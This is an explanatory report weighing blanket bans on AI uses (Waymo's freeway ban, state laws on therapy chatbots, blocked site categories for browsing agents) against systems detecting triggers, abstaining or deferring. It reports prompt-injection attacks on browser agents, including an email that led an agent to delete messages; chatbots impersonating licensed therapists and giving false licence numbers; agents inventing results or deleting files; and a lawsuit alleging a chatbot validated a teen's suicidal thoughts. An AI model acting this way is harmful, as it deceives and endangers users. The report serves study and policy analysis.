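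Police officers directing traffic are a clearer example of what the ban leaves out. On the same day as the recall for closed freeway lanes, Waymo filed a second recall, following a collision, to improve how its cars respond to manual traffic control at intersections. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

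A freeway ban could not have prevented that collision, because the trigger was at an intersection. But the car that tried to pass the traffic break on Interstate 280 also failed to respond properly to officers directing traffic. The two failures may have different causes in the software, but if they share one, the freeway order covers only part of a weakness that also appears at crashes, power cuts and sporting events in the middle of a city.

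The DMV's condition for lifting the order has a similar mismatch. The department wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways, though these hazards also occur on the streets that the order leaves open. The department had evidence of repeated failures on freeways, where a mistake at full speed could kill a worker, so it may reasonably have required less assurance for slower roads. But the order would be easier to defend if Waymo or the department published how often the cars enter closed lanes on streets.

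The ban also stopped at the regulator's border, which had nothing to do with the weakness. The first six events happened in Phoenix, where Waymo could still lawfully send driverless cars onto freeways after 11 November. Waymo's own nationwide pause kept its cars off freeways the ban didn't cover. A company that disagreed with the regulator could have kept driving on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin until somebody there acted too.

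### Why regulators and companies use such bans

A crude ban can start before anyone understands the fault. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood and on the day after the Bay Area incursions. In the second case, the company said it was still looking for the root causes. A software fix for those incursions began reaching the cars four weeks later, and it was not enough.

Compliance with a ban is also easy to check. The DMV only has to establish whether a driverless car was on a freeway, and location records or a passing motorist's video can settle that. A rule against entering closed lanes would be far more precise, but closed lanes were already off limits to everyone and the cars entered them anyway. To enforce such a rule in advance, the DMV would have to judge whether the software could follow it, and that is what is in doubt.

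A ban also doesn't rely on the faulty part of the system. In the flood case, the cars could avoid risky roads without having to respond correctly to water. This only works if the system can reliably identify the boundary, as it can with a mapped freeway.

Bans also cover triggers that nobody has found yet. If engineers had fixed only the response to cones, the cars could still have overtaken a traffic break. The freeway order covers both failures, along with any other mistakes the cars might make at 65 mph. Because any list of triggers is incomplete, this may be the best argument for banning a whole domain in which several different failures have already appeared. One failure with a known cause is a much weaker reason, because the system may have no other problems in that domain.

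### Where the banned trips go

If driverless cars are banned from freeways, some passengers will take a slower driverless trip on city streets, where there are more intersections and so more chances to meet an officer directing traffic or a stopped school bus. Others will drive themselves or hire a human driver, and some will stay at home. The ban's effect on safety therefore depends on which of these replaces the freeway trip.

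Waymo has published figures that suggest the second option would lead to more injury crashes. The company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its rider-only miles, and 95% fewer serious ones, Potter reports. Suppose that the first figure held on freeways and that human drivers took over every banned trip. For every 100 injury crashes the human drivers had, Waymo cars would have had 18, so the ban would add 82. To be worthwhile on this measure, the ban would have to prevent some harm that those 18 crashes don't include.

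There may be such harm. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the freeway incursions, so its crash record contains almost nothing about what happens when a car hits a road crew at speed. The ban aims to prevent a rare and severe event that has not yet occurred. The 82% figure also covers all of Waymo's driverless travel, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways. Neither side of the comparison is known well enough to say whether California's order makes travel safer overall.

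The ban also removes a source of evidence, because driverless cars that stay off freeways will not enter closed lanes there, whether or not the software has improved. Waymo's tests with specialists behind the wheel, ready to take over, provide some of that evidence, since those cars still encounter cones and closed ramps. But the tests will produce it more slowly than the commercial fleet did, and even that fleet recorded only 11 incidents in 40 days.

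A narrower restriction would take away less service. Road agencies plan many closures ahead, so an operator could bar its cars from those ramps and lanes during the scheduled hours and leave the rest of the freeway open. Such a ban could have a very high concentration. It would miss crews who start early, move their cones or respond to a burst pipe, and in an emergency the operator would have to draw a temporary boundary that day. Waymo tried a version of this in June, when it added operational changes for planned construction zones to its new software, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

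## What does banning a task or a use achieve?

A ban on a task or a use bars companies from selling an AI system for that purpose and makes clear who is responsible if they do. It doesn't stop people from bringing the same problem to a system sold for something else. A self-driving car can use a map to tell where a freeway ends, but therapy has no similar boundary for a system to check. A company can avoid describing its product as therapy, and a user may never think of their conversations that way.

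### Lines drawn around intended use

Medical device rules depend on intended use, so a company needs the regulator's permission to sell a program that treats depression but not to sell a general assistant, even if many of the assistant's users are depressed. Woebot, a therapy chatbot with pre-scripted replies, closed its consumer app in 2025 after serving about 1.5 million people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 903* (2026) attributes the closure to problems with authorisation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and to competition from language models such as ChatGPT.

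The European Union's AI Act also sorts systems largely by use. It bans a few practices outright and classes other uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. High-risk systems are lawful, but their providers must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight.

Those requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, moved their start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the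 European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

A general-purpose model is hard to place in a list of uses. The Act regulates the model itself in a separate chapter and applies the high-risk category to systems, such as a chatbot built on the model. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses would then count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing encourages them. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide how the Act is interpreted.

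The classification does not change from one conversation to the next. If the provider marketed the chatbot for everything, it was already a high-risk system before the user who was planning dinner mentioned stroke symptoms. If the provider clearly excluded medical triage, the emergency falls outside the intended purpose. Either way, the classification does not help the chatbot notice the stroke.

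Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this, and the amendment's recitals extend it to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, even if the provider calls them photo editors.

### What Illinois forbids

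Illinois's law on AI in therapy, *Public Act 104-0054*, took effect on 1 August 2025. It contains two restrictions, which apply to different people.

Under one of the Act's bans, no person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

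The other applies to licensed professionals such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, but not to physicians. They may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary work, such as keeping notes. If AI helps with supplementary work on a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first consent in writing. Professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, produce unreviewed treatment plans, or detect emotions.

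Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help material that does not claim to offer therapy. It does not restrict the person seeking help.

It is less clear whether the law covers a general chatbot that a user confides in. The Act's definition of "therapeutic communication" includes offering empathy to someone in distress, which general chatbots often do. But that definition covers only clinical or professional settings, and the Act uses it only to limit what licensed professionals may delegate. The Act would therefore apply to the maker of a general chatbot only through its restriction on offering therapy to the public.

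The regulator could argue that a chatbot that coaches someone through panic attacks every night provides a service that improves mental health, whatever its maker calls it. The maker could reply that the Act defines therapy by the purpose for which a service is provided, and that it provides the chatbot as a general assistant. The maker's reading seems stronger, because the exemption for self-help material also depends on whether the material purports to be therapy.

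The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported similar doubts about whether a disclaimer would be enough to comply. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department that enforces the law, declined to discuss examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law". The law firm Baker Botts advises developers not to market products as "therapy" unless a licensed professional will supervise their use. A developer might therefore be able to comply by rewriting the product description without changing the software.

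### Enforcement and where users went

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, or IDFPR (2025), can investigate any suspected violation, but the Daily Herald reports that the department will rely on complaints. Complaints work better for false advertising, which anyone can see, than for a missed crisis, because the user may not realise that the chatbot missed anything.

An early effect of Illinois' ban on AI therapy was that Ash, a specialised AI therapy provider, blocked users in the state while it waited for clarity about the rules, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. There seems to be no published count of where those users went. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* predicted in its headline that people would keep turning to chatbots for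 help. The California committee cites a 2025 study in which nearly half of respondents with mental health difficulties had already used a chatbot for psychological support.

The ban's effect on safety depends on how many users switch to a general assistant and how well it handles crises. Suppose, using invented figures, that a specialised product mishandles 2% of its users' crises and a general assistant mishandles 5%. If more than 40% of the specialised product's users move to the general assistant, AI will mishandle more crises after the ban than before. If the general assistant handles crises better, AI will mishandle fewer even if every user switches. Neither calculation includes people who stop using AI and get no help. The committee notes that nearly half of US adults with mental health needs report barriers to care.

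State authorities have also used other laws against chatbots that pose as professionals. In October 2026, Illinois joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in the bankruptcy case of the company behind Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, some of which present themselves as psychologists or therapists. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the potential violations the states found as consumer protection and privacy matters.

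Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May over characters that claimed to be licensed. A reporter then tried other companion and role-playing sites, and chatbots on five of them gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted (White 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). On some sites the reporter first had to write a description of a doctor, so a company cannot prevent this just by removing its own therapist characters.

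More states have passed laws since Illinois did. In October, Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey published by an app maker, counted six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. In November, Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted seven with bans. Ruder's list adds Colorado and Maine and leaves out Utah, which permits mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI.

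According to Moen, Rhode Island copied Illinois's structure almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version that month. Tennessee's law, in force since July, only forbids advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Nevada's 2025 law forbids AI providers from claiming a system is a therapist, and from offering one "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental health care. A general assistant probably falls outside that wording. Other state laws instead require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, a rule that applies wherever the situation comes up.

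California's SB 903 would have banned companies from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots. Unlike the Illinois law, the version that the committee analysed in July exempted FDA-cleared tools for their approved use, so a product with good enough evidence could have become exempt. The final bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

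### Do labels track ability?

A task ban meant to contain a capability gap makes sense only if the system does worse on tasks that fit the label than on others. The evidence on therapy chatbots is mixed. In a two-week trial with 70 college students, Woebot users ended up with less depression than the comparison group. The California committee says early studies of therapy chatbots showed about half the benefit of conventional cognitive behavioural therapy, mostly in people with mild to moderate difficulties. Experts are more worried about adolescents and people in extreme distress, but the label "therapy" covers them as well as people with milder difficulties.

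Serious failures may also happen in products that aren't sold as therapy. The committee describes three lawsuits by parents. Two involve Character.AI characters that allegedly posed as a therapist or a psychologist, and a ban on AI therapy might cover those. In the third, the parents allege that ChatGPT, a general assistant, validated their 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts over several months before his death. If the allegations are accurate, a ban on products sold as therapy would have missed that case. Three lawsuits can't show how common such failures are in either kind of product.

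A 2023 experiment tested more directly how much performance can vary within one kind of work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks the AI can do and tasks that seem about as hard but that it can't do.

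Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in developing and launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that graders scored more than 40% higher. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, by making the figures misleading without details from the interviews. About 84% of consultants without AI gave the right answer, compared with 60–70% of those with it.

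The shoe project and the brand problem would both fit under "business consulting". Banning GPT-4 from consulting would have lost a firm the large gains on the shoe project, while allowing it would have meant more wrong answers on the brand problem. However, the researchers chose the brand problem to make GPT-4 fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often consultants face problems like it. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models might solve the problem easily.

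Newer models can still perform unevenly within a task. In the test by Repantis and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 did far worse on table-lookup questions that needed a long chain of lookups than on the others. A ban on table lookups would rule out a task the model usually does well. A limit on chain length would be much better, but users may not know how many lookups their question needs.

### Websites and actions that agents may not touch

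Developers have blocked some browsing agents from whole categories of websites and actions. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that works inside Chrome. Its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, said the agent could not use sites in high-risk categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. The main concern was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Across 123 test cases, these attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added safeguards and 11.2% afterwards.

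OpenAI took a similar approach with Operator, a browsing agent it released in January 2025 and later merged into ChatGPT. The company trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as those on job applications.

These categories reflect how harmful a mistake would be more than how likely it is. A bank's transfer form may be simpler than an airline's booking page, but a wrong transfer can be much harder to undo. Blocking bank sites, like banning freeway driving, can therefore make sense even if failures are no more common there than elsewhere.

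Banning some sites still leaves many harmful mistakes on the permitted ones. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of 100 tasks without safeguards, in which the agent made 13 errors that would have caused the user some trouble. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were irreversible or potentially severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. A ban on banking would have prevented neither of those. In one of Anthropic's tests, a malicious email led the agent to delete the user's messages, and the blocked categories the company named did not include email.

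Both companies therefore also made their agents ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as purchases. This handoff depends on the agent recognising that an action needs confirmation.

The file deletions of 2026 suggest that it is better to restrict operations than tasks or uses. An agent that could read and create files, but not delete or overwrite them, could have attempted the backup, the page renumbering and the test-copy edit without destroying the originals. The harm occurs in the operation itself, and the operating system can block that operation without relying on the agent's judgement. However, the restriction would interfere with the many legitimate jobs that involve deleting something. It also has to cover every way of destroying a file, including moving another file on top of it.

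### What a label does well

Supporters of therapy bans are partly concerned with deception, which is a separate problem from missed crises. The Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to regulators alleging that therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio impersonated licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Someone in distress is poorly placed to check such claims and may reveal things because they believe them. A rule about labels deals with this directly, because the false label is the harm. Investigators can also test for it by asking the chatbot whether it has a licence.

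A label also establishes who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under the Illinois law, a professional who uses AI for permitted support keeps full responsibility for its output, so a client knows who is accountable. SB 903 would have made employers responsible for legal compliance when they required or authorised the AI, while professionals remained responsible for using it in a clinically appropriate way. Responsibility is less certain under rules that depend on detecting a trigger, because the parties may later disagree about whether the trigger was present.

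Like the freeway order, a use ban also covers weaknesses nobody has found yet, if they appear in products sold for the banned use. Such a ban is a reasonable precaution when the people affected are vulnerable and the evidence comes from short trials with students.

Some reasons for banning a use of AI do not depend on how well the system performs. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation said that the Illinois law would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. Better software would weaken the first reason for the ban but not the second. A legislature that wants a ban to end when the system improves should therefore state which purpose the ban serves.

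### Ban lists and permission lists

A ban list allows every use that it doesn't mention. The AI Act's high-risk list imposes duties instead of prohibiting uses, but it works like a ban list because unlisted uses escape those duties. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, but a new use can spread in the meantime. A permission list allows only the uses that it names. Medical device authorisation works this way, since a company may market a device only for the purposes that the regulator has accepted.

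Illinois uses both kinds of ban. Members of the public may use AI for anything, and companies may offer them anything except therapy. Licensed professionals may use AI in therapy only for the two kinds of support the Act permits. The stricter rule therefore applies to the people best able to notice an AI's mistakes. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the standard of professional care, but not if it is to keep AI away from people who can't judge it.

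The choice between a permission list and a ban list depends on how much a mistake on an unlisted request is likely to cost. Suppose an unlisted request is worth $2 to the user if an agent handles it correctly and costs $500 if it doesn't. Allowing such requests does more harm than good if the agent fails more than about 0.4% of the time. If a mistake costs only $10, the threshold rises to about 17%. A permission list therefore suits payments and permanent deletions, while a ban list suits recipe suggestions and first drafts, where the user can easily discard a bad result.

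Developers can combine bans with user permissions. Anthropic blocked its browser agent from certain categories of sites, and users could also grant or withdraw its access to particular websites. A user who allowed only a calendar and a library catalogue would have kept the agent away from most of the web, including sites that Anthropic had not thought to block. But the agent could still have made mistakes within the calendar, such as putting a medication reminder on the wrong day.

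## Can a system tell when it has met a trigger?

A system can often recognise a trigger that its developers have trained it to spot, but it is much less likely to notice that it is about to fail for a reason nobody has identified. Trigger detection can draw on three abilities, and a system may have one without the others.

A system may notice an input unlike the data it learned from, such as a horse on a freeway. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A system may also estimate its own chance of error, even when nothing looks odd. For example, a chatbot could be unsure of a drug dose that a user asks about in ordinary words. Or a system may recognise a named trigger, such as the extended stop arm of a school bus. Developers can train for this with labelled examples because they know what to label.

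If nobody has identified the trigger, only the first two abilities can help. Until Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school bus fault in October 2025, they could not have trained a detector for the combination of circumstances that triggered it. A detector for unusual inputs probably wouldn't have helped either, because school buses are a common sight. The cars would have needed to estimate that their decision to move off was likely to be wrong.

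### When to decline

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, it should answer only when the expected cost of an error is below the cost of declining. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, an error costs *C* and declining costs *d*, it should answer only when (1 − *p*) × *C* < *d*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *d*/*C*. For example, if an error costs $10 and declining costs $1, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

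Researchers call this approach selective prediction and judge it by two numbers. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as coverage increases.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests. It is 99% likely to be right on each of 500 requests, 95% on each of 300, 80% on each of 150 and 40% on each of the remaining 50. The table shows what happens if it starts with the requests it is surest about. The total cost uses the prices above.

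| Requests answered | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $550 |
| 800 | 80% | 20 | 2.5% | $400 |
| 950 | 95% | 50 | 5.3% | $550 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80 | 8.0% | $800 |

Answering 800 requests costs the least, and the 90% threshold gives the same number. If an error cost $50, the threshold would be 98% and the system should answer only 500.

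All of this depends on the quality of the estimates. They should be calibrated, so that the system is right in about 90% of the cases where it estimates a 90% chance of being right. They should also discriminate, meaning they are higher for cases the system gets right than for cases it gets wrong. A developer can often fix poor calibration by lowering every estimate, but that doesn't change which cases have the highest estimates. If the estimates don't discriminate at all, declining the 20% of cases with the lowest estimates removes only about 20% of the errors.

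A low selective risk also doesn't show that the system declines requests that contain a trigger. If one request in 10,000 contains a trigger and the system confidently gets every one of these wrong, the mistakes add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate.

### Deferring to someone who may also be wrong

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining a case. But whoever receives the case can also make mistakes, and will find some cases harder than others. In *learning to defer*, developers train the system to compare its own likely error with the receiver's on the same kind of case.

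For example, suppose software has a 70% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly. With a 90% threshold, the scan would go to a radiologist. But if radiologists read only 60% of similar scans correctly, the software should read it. A scan that the software has a 95% chance of reading correctly might still go to a radiologist if radiologists almost never misread that kind.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tried this on past medical records in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Their system, CoDoC, used an existing diagnostic AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses to learn which ranges of scores to trust and which to defer to a clinician. On UK breast-screening records, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two readers examine each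 scan and an arbitrator settles disagreements. The share of cancers missed stayed the same, and the clinicians' workload fell by 66%. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

The clinicians had made their decisions before CoDoC existed, so the study doesn't show how well they would read scans if they received only those that were difficult for the AI. A model of the receiver can also go out of date, for instance when a hospital hires new staff.

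Software agents seem to be poor judges of the models they send questions to. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes agents that could send questions to a specialist model. On a set of astronomy questions, the specialist was weaker than the agent's own underlying model, but the agents rarely declined to use it. They may have assumed that a specialist must be better, or failed to test how well they could answer alone.

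### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods use a system's scores to produce a list of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The system can act when the list has only one answer and pass on the case when it has more.

Suppose a hospital has 999 scans with confirmed diagnoses. For each scan, the software scores how implausible the correct diagnosis is, given the scan. The hospital takes the 900th-lowest score as its cut-off. For a new scan, the software lists every diagnosis that scores at or below the cut-off. If the new scan comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among the old scores. The correct diagnosis therefore has at least a 900 in 1,000 chance of being on the list. This holds even for bad software, though its lists will be long.

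The guarantee is an average over all scans, so it can hold while the software fails on every trigger. Suppose 1% of scans contain a trigger and the software leaves the correct diagnosis off the list for all of them. It can still reach 90% overall by including the correct diagnosis for 90.9% of the other scans. If triggers later make up 20% of scans, the same software's overall figure drops to about 73%.

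A new scanner, a different group of patients or a software update can make new cases differ from the calibration data. Statisticians can reweight the calibration cases if they know how the mix has changed. But they can't work out a weight for a trigger that nobody has identified, and reweighting can't correct for a trigger if the calibration data contain no examples of it.

### The limits of spotting unusual inputs

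Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that, under some conditions, no method can reliably learn to spot unfamiliar inputs. In their setup, a method trains only on familiar examples and then faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. It succeeds if, with enough training examples, it performs nearly as well as the best detector it could have chosen, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear.

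A system cannot learn to tell when it has met an unfamiliar input if such inputs can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on ordinary conversations about cooking. In one case, the unfamiliar inputs it later meets are stroke symptoms that users mention in passing, such as a clumsy hand. In another, they are messages in an alphabet the chatbot has never seen. The best detector for the first case flags mentions of a clumsy hand, though it also flags a few cooks who are just tired. In the second case, flagging those mentions would only cause false alarms. The training conversations are the same in both cases, so the system cannot tell from them which detector it needs.

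Even without overlap, learning is impossible if the learner can choose only among detectors of limited complexity and those detectors can accept infinitely many inputs. Learning is possible if there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the learner has a wide enough range of detectors to choose from.

A follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024), points out that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that out-of-distribution detectors work reasonably well despite the pessimistic theory. Several of the negative results become positive if the amount of training data needed can depend on the situation, rather than one amount having to suffice for all. But a developer who doesn't know what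 unfamiliar inputs to expect may not know how much data is enough.

The theorems don't apply once a developer has examples of the trigger to train on. They are a problem mainly for detecting triggers that the developer hasn't identified and that look like ordinary use, such as stroke symptoms mentioned in a conversation about dinner.

### Most alarms for a rare trigger are false

Even a good detector for a named trigger will raise many false alarms if the trigger is rare. Suppose people use a system a million times and 100 of those uses contain a trigger. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch 95 triggers and miss 5. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 uses without a trigger, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) would be real.

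Such a detector can still be much more precise than a ban. It interrupts about 1% of use and catches 95% of the triggers, a concentration of about 94, compared with 8 for the hypothetical ban on night-time freeway driving.

There are about 105 false alarms for every trigger caught, so stopping at each alarm makes sense if a missed trigger does more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless stop. Driving past a bus while children are getting off would probably meet that threshold, but a chatbot suggesting a mediocre recipe would not.

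For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 ordinary uses. A stricter detector could achieve this but would miss more triggers. Alternatively, a second detector could run whenever the first one fires. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the pair would catch about 90 triggers and raise only about 100 false alarms. However, two detectors that rely on the same camera will often be wrong about the same blurred image.

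### Whether language models decline when they don't know

Current language models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack a fact. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering without looking anything up. They are told to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

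The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly correctly or refused to answer. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions, not half of all questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can know a lot and still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

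The published scores are enough to estimate coverage and selective risk for three of the models. In the estimates below, partly correct answers count as refusals.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 83% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and Gemini 4 Argon gave the fewest wrong ones. As in Chow's rule, which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, Gemini 4 Carbon is the best of the three. If a wrong answer does more than roughly four times that much harm, Gemini 4 Argon is the best.

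Declining too often is also a problem. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a different test of factual knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined about half of the questions. But caution doesn't always reduce the number of good answers. In the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of questions, but Llama gave wrong ones for 30% and Gemma for 59%.

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information or assume something false. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions like these from 20 datasets, and found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) attributes part of the problem to how models respond after detecting such a question. The reasoning models in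 that study registered internally that a problem was unsolvable, but their answers did not indicate this.

All of these tests are easier than the stroke example in one respect, because every item is a question the model could decline. Someone who mentions a clumsy hand while planning dinner hasn't asked about it, so the chatbot would have to notice that the remark matters before its confidence in a medical answer could help.

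### Agents that predict their own failure

Agents tend to overestimate their chances of completing a job. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked the same models to estimate the probability that each solution was correct. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 77%. The figures were 35% and 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5.

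The agents were also poor at telling their successes from their failures. The AUC, here the probability that an agent rates a random success above a random failure, was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, though the differences could be due to chance. Seeing a plausible-looking solution may have raised the models' confidence more than it helped them judge whether they had succeeded.

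Kaddour and colleagues then told the models to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a task had succeeded. The share of failed tasks that the models rated at least 70% likely to have succeeded fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates as much for correct code as for faulty code, which improves calibration but doesn't help anyone choose which code to check.

Overconfidence also leads agents to take on work they should refuse. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models received nine offers of programming work in sequence. They earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and could complete about half of the jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing.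 Both models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, close to what Chow's rule prescribes, but their values of *p* were too high.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (November 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. The agents forecast near-complete success at the start and lowered their forecasts as they worked. Their judgements after finishing were more accurate than their first forecasts, but they had also become more confident. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy still averaged 9.2 to 35.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

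Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model state its confidence at every step of a task and rewarded it when that confidence matched the eventual outcome. In three simulated environments, the AUC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Some of that gain came from using length as a clue, since long attempts tend to fail. A formula using only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained model in two of the environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the AUC was still 0.63 to 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training.

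The trained agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Predicting which tasks it would fail would not have prevented the backup deletion, where the agent needed to notice that one attempt at a routine job had gone wrong.

### Recognising a problem and acting on it

An agent can identify a problem and carry on anyway. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave an agent built on GPT-5.5 64 computer tasks that it could not properly complete. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of the tasks (84.4%), but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 (40.6%).

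Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software to put around the model, which raised the share of fully correct responses from 45.3% to 93.8% on the tasks they used for the search. The results of a similar search for a retail agent did not carry over to new tasks. On those, the agent got no better at stopping when it should, with the share staying at 25%, and its success on tasks it *could* complete fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

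If developers can name the conditions for stopping, they can check for them outside the model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and server administration. Before each action, separate software checked for three reasons to pause: a missing input, an unconfirmed fact or a missing approval. A second model judged the approvals. With seven models tested as the agent, the checks led to a block or pause in 87.5–90.8% of the hazardous scenarios, and the agents completed 75–91.7% of the safe ones.

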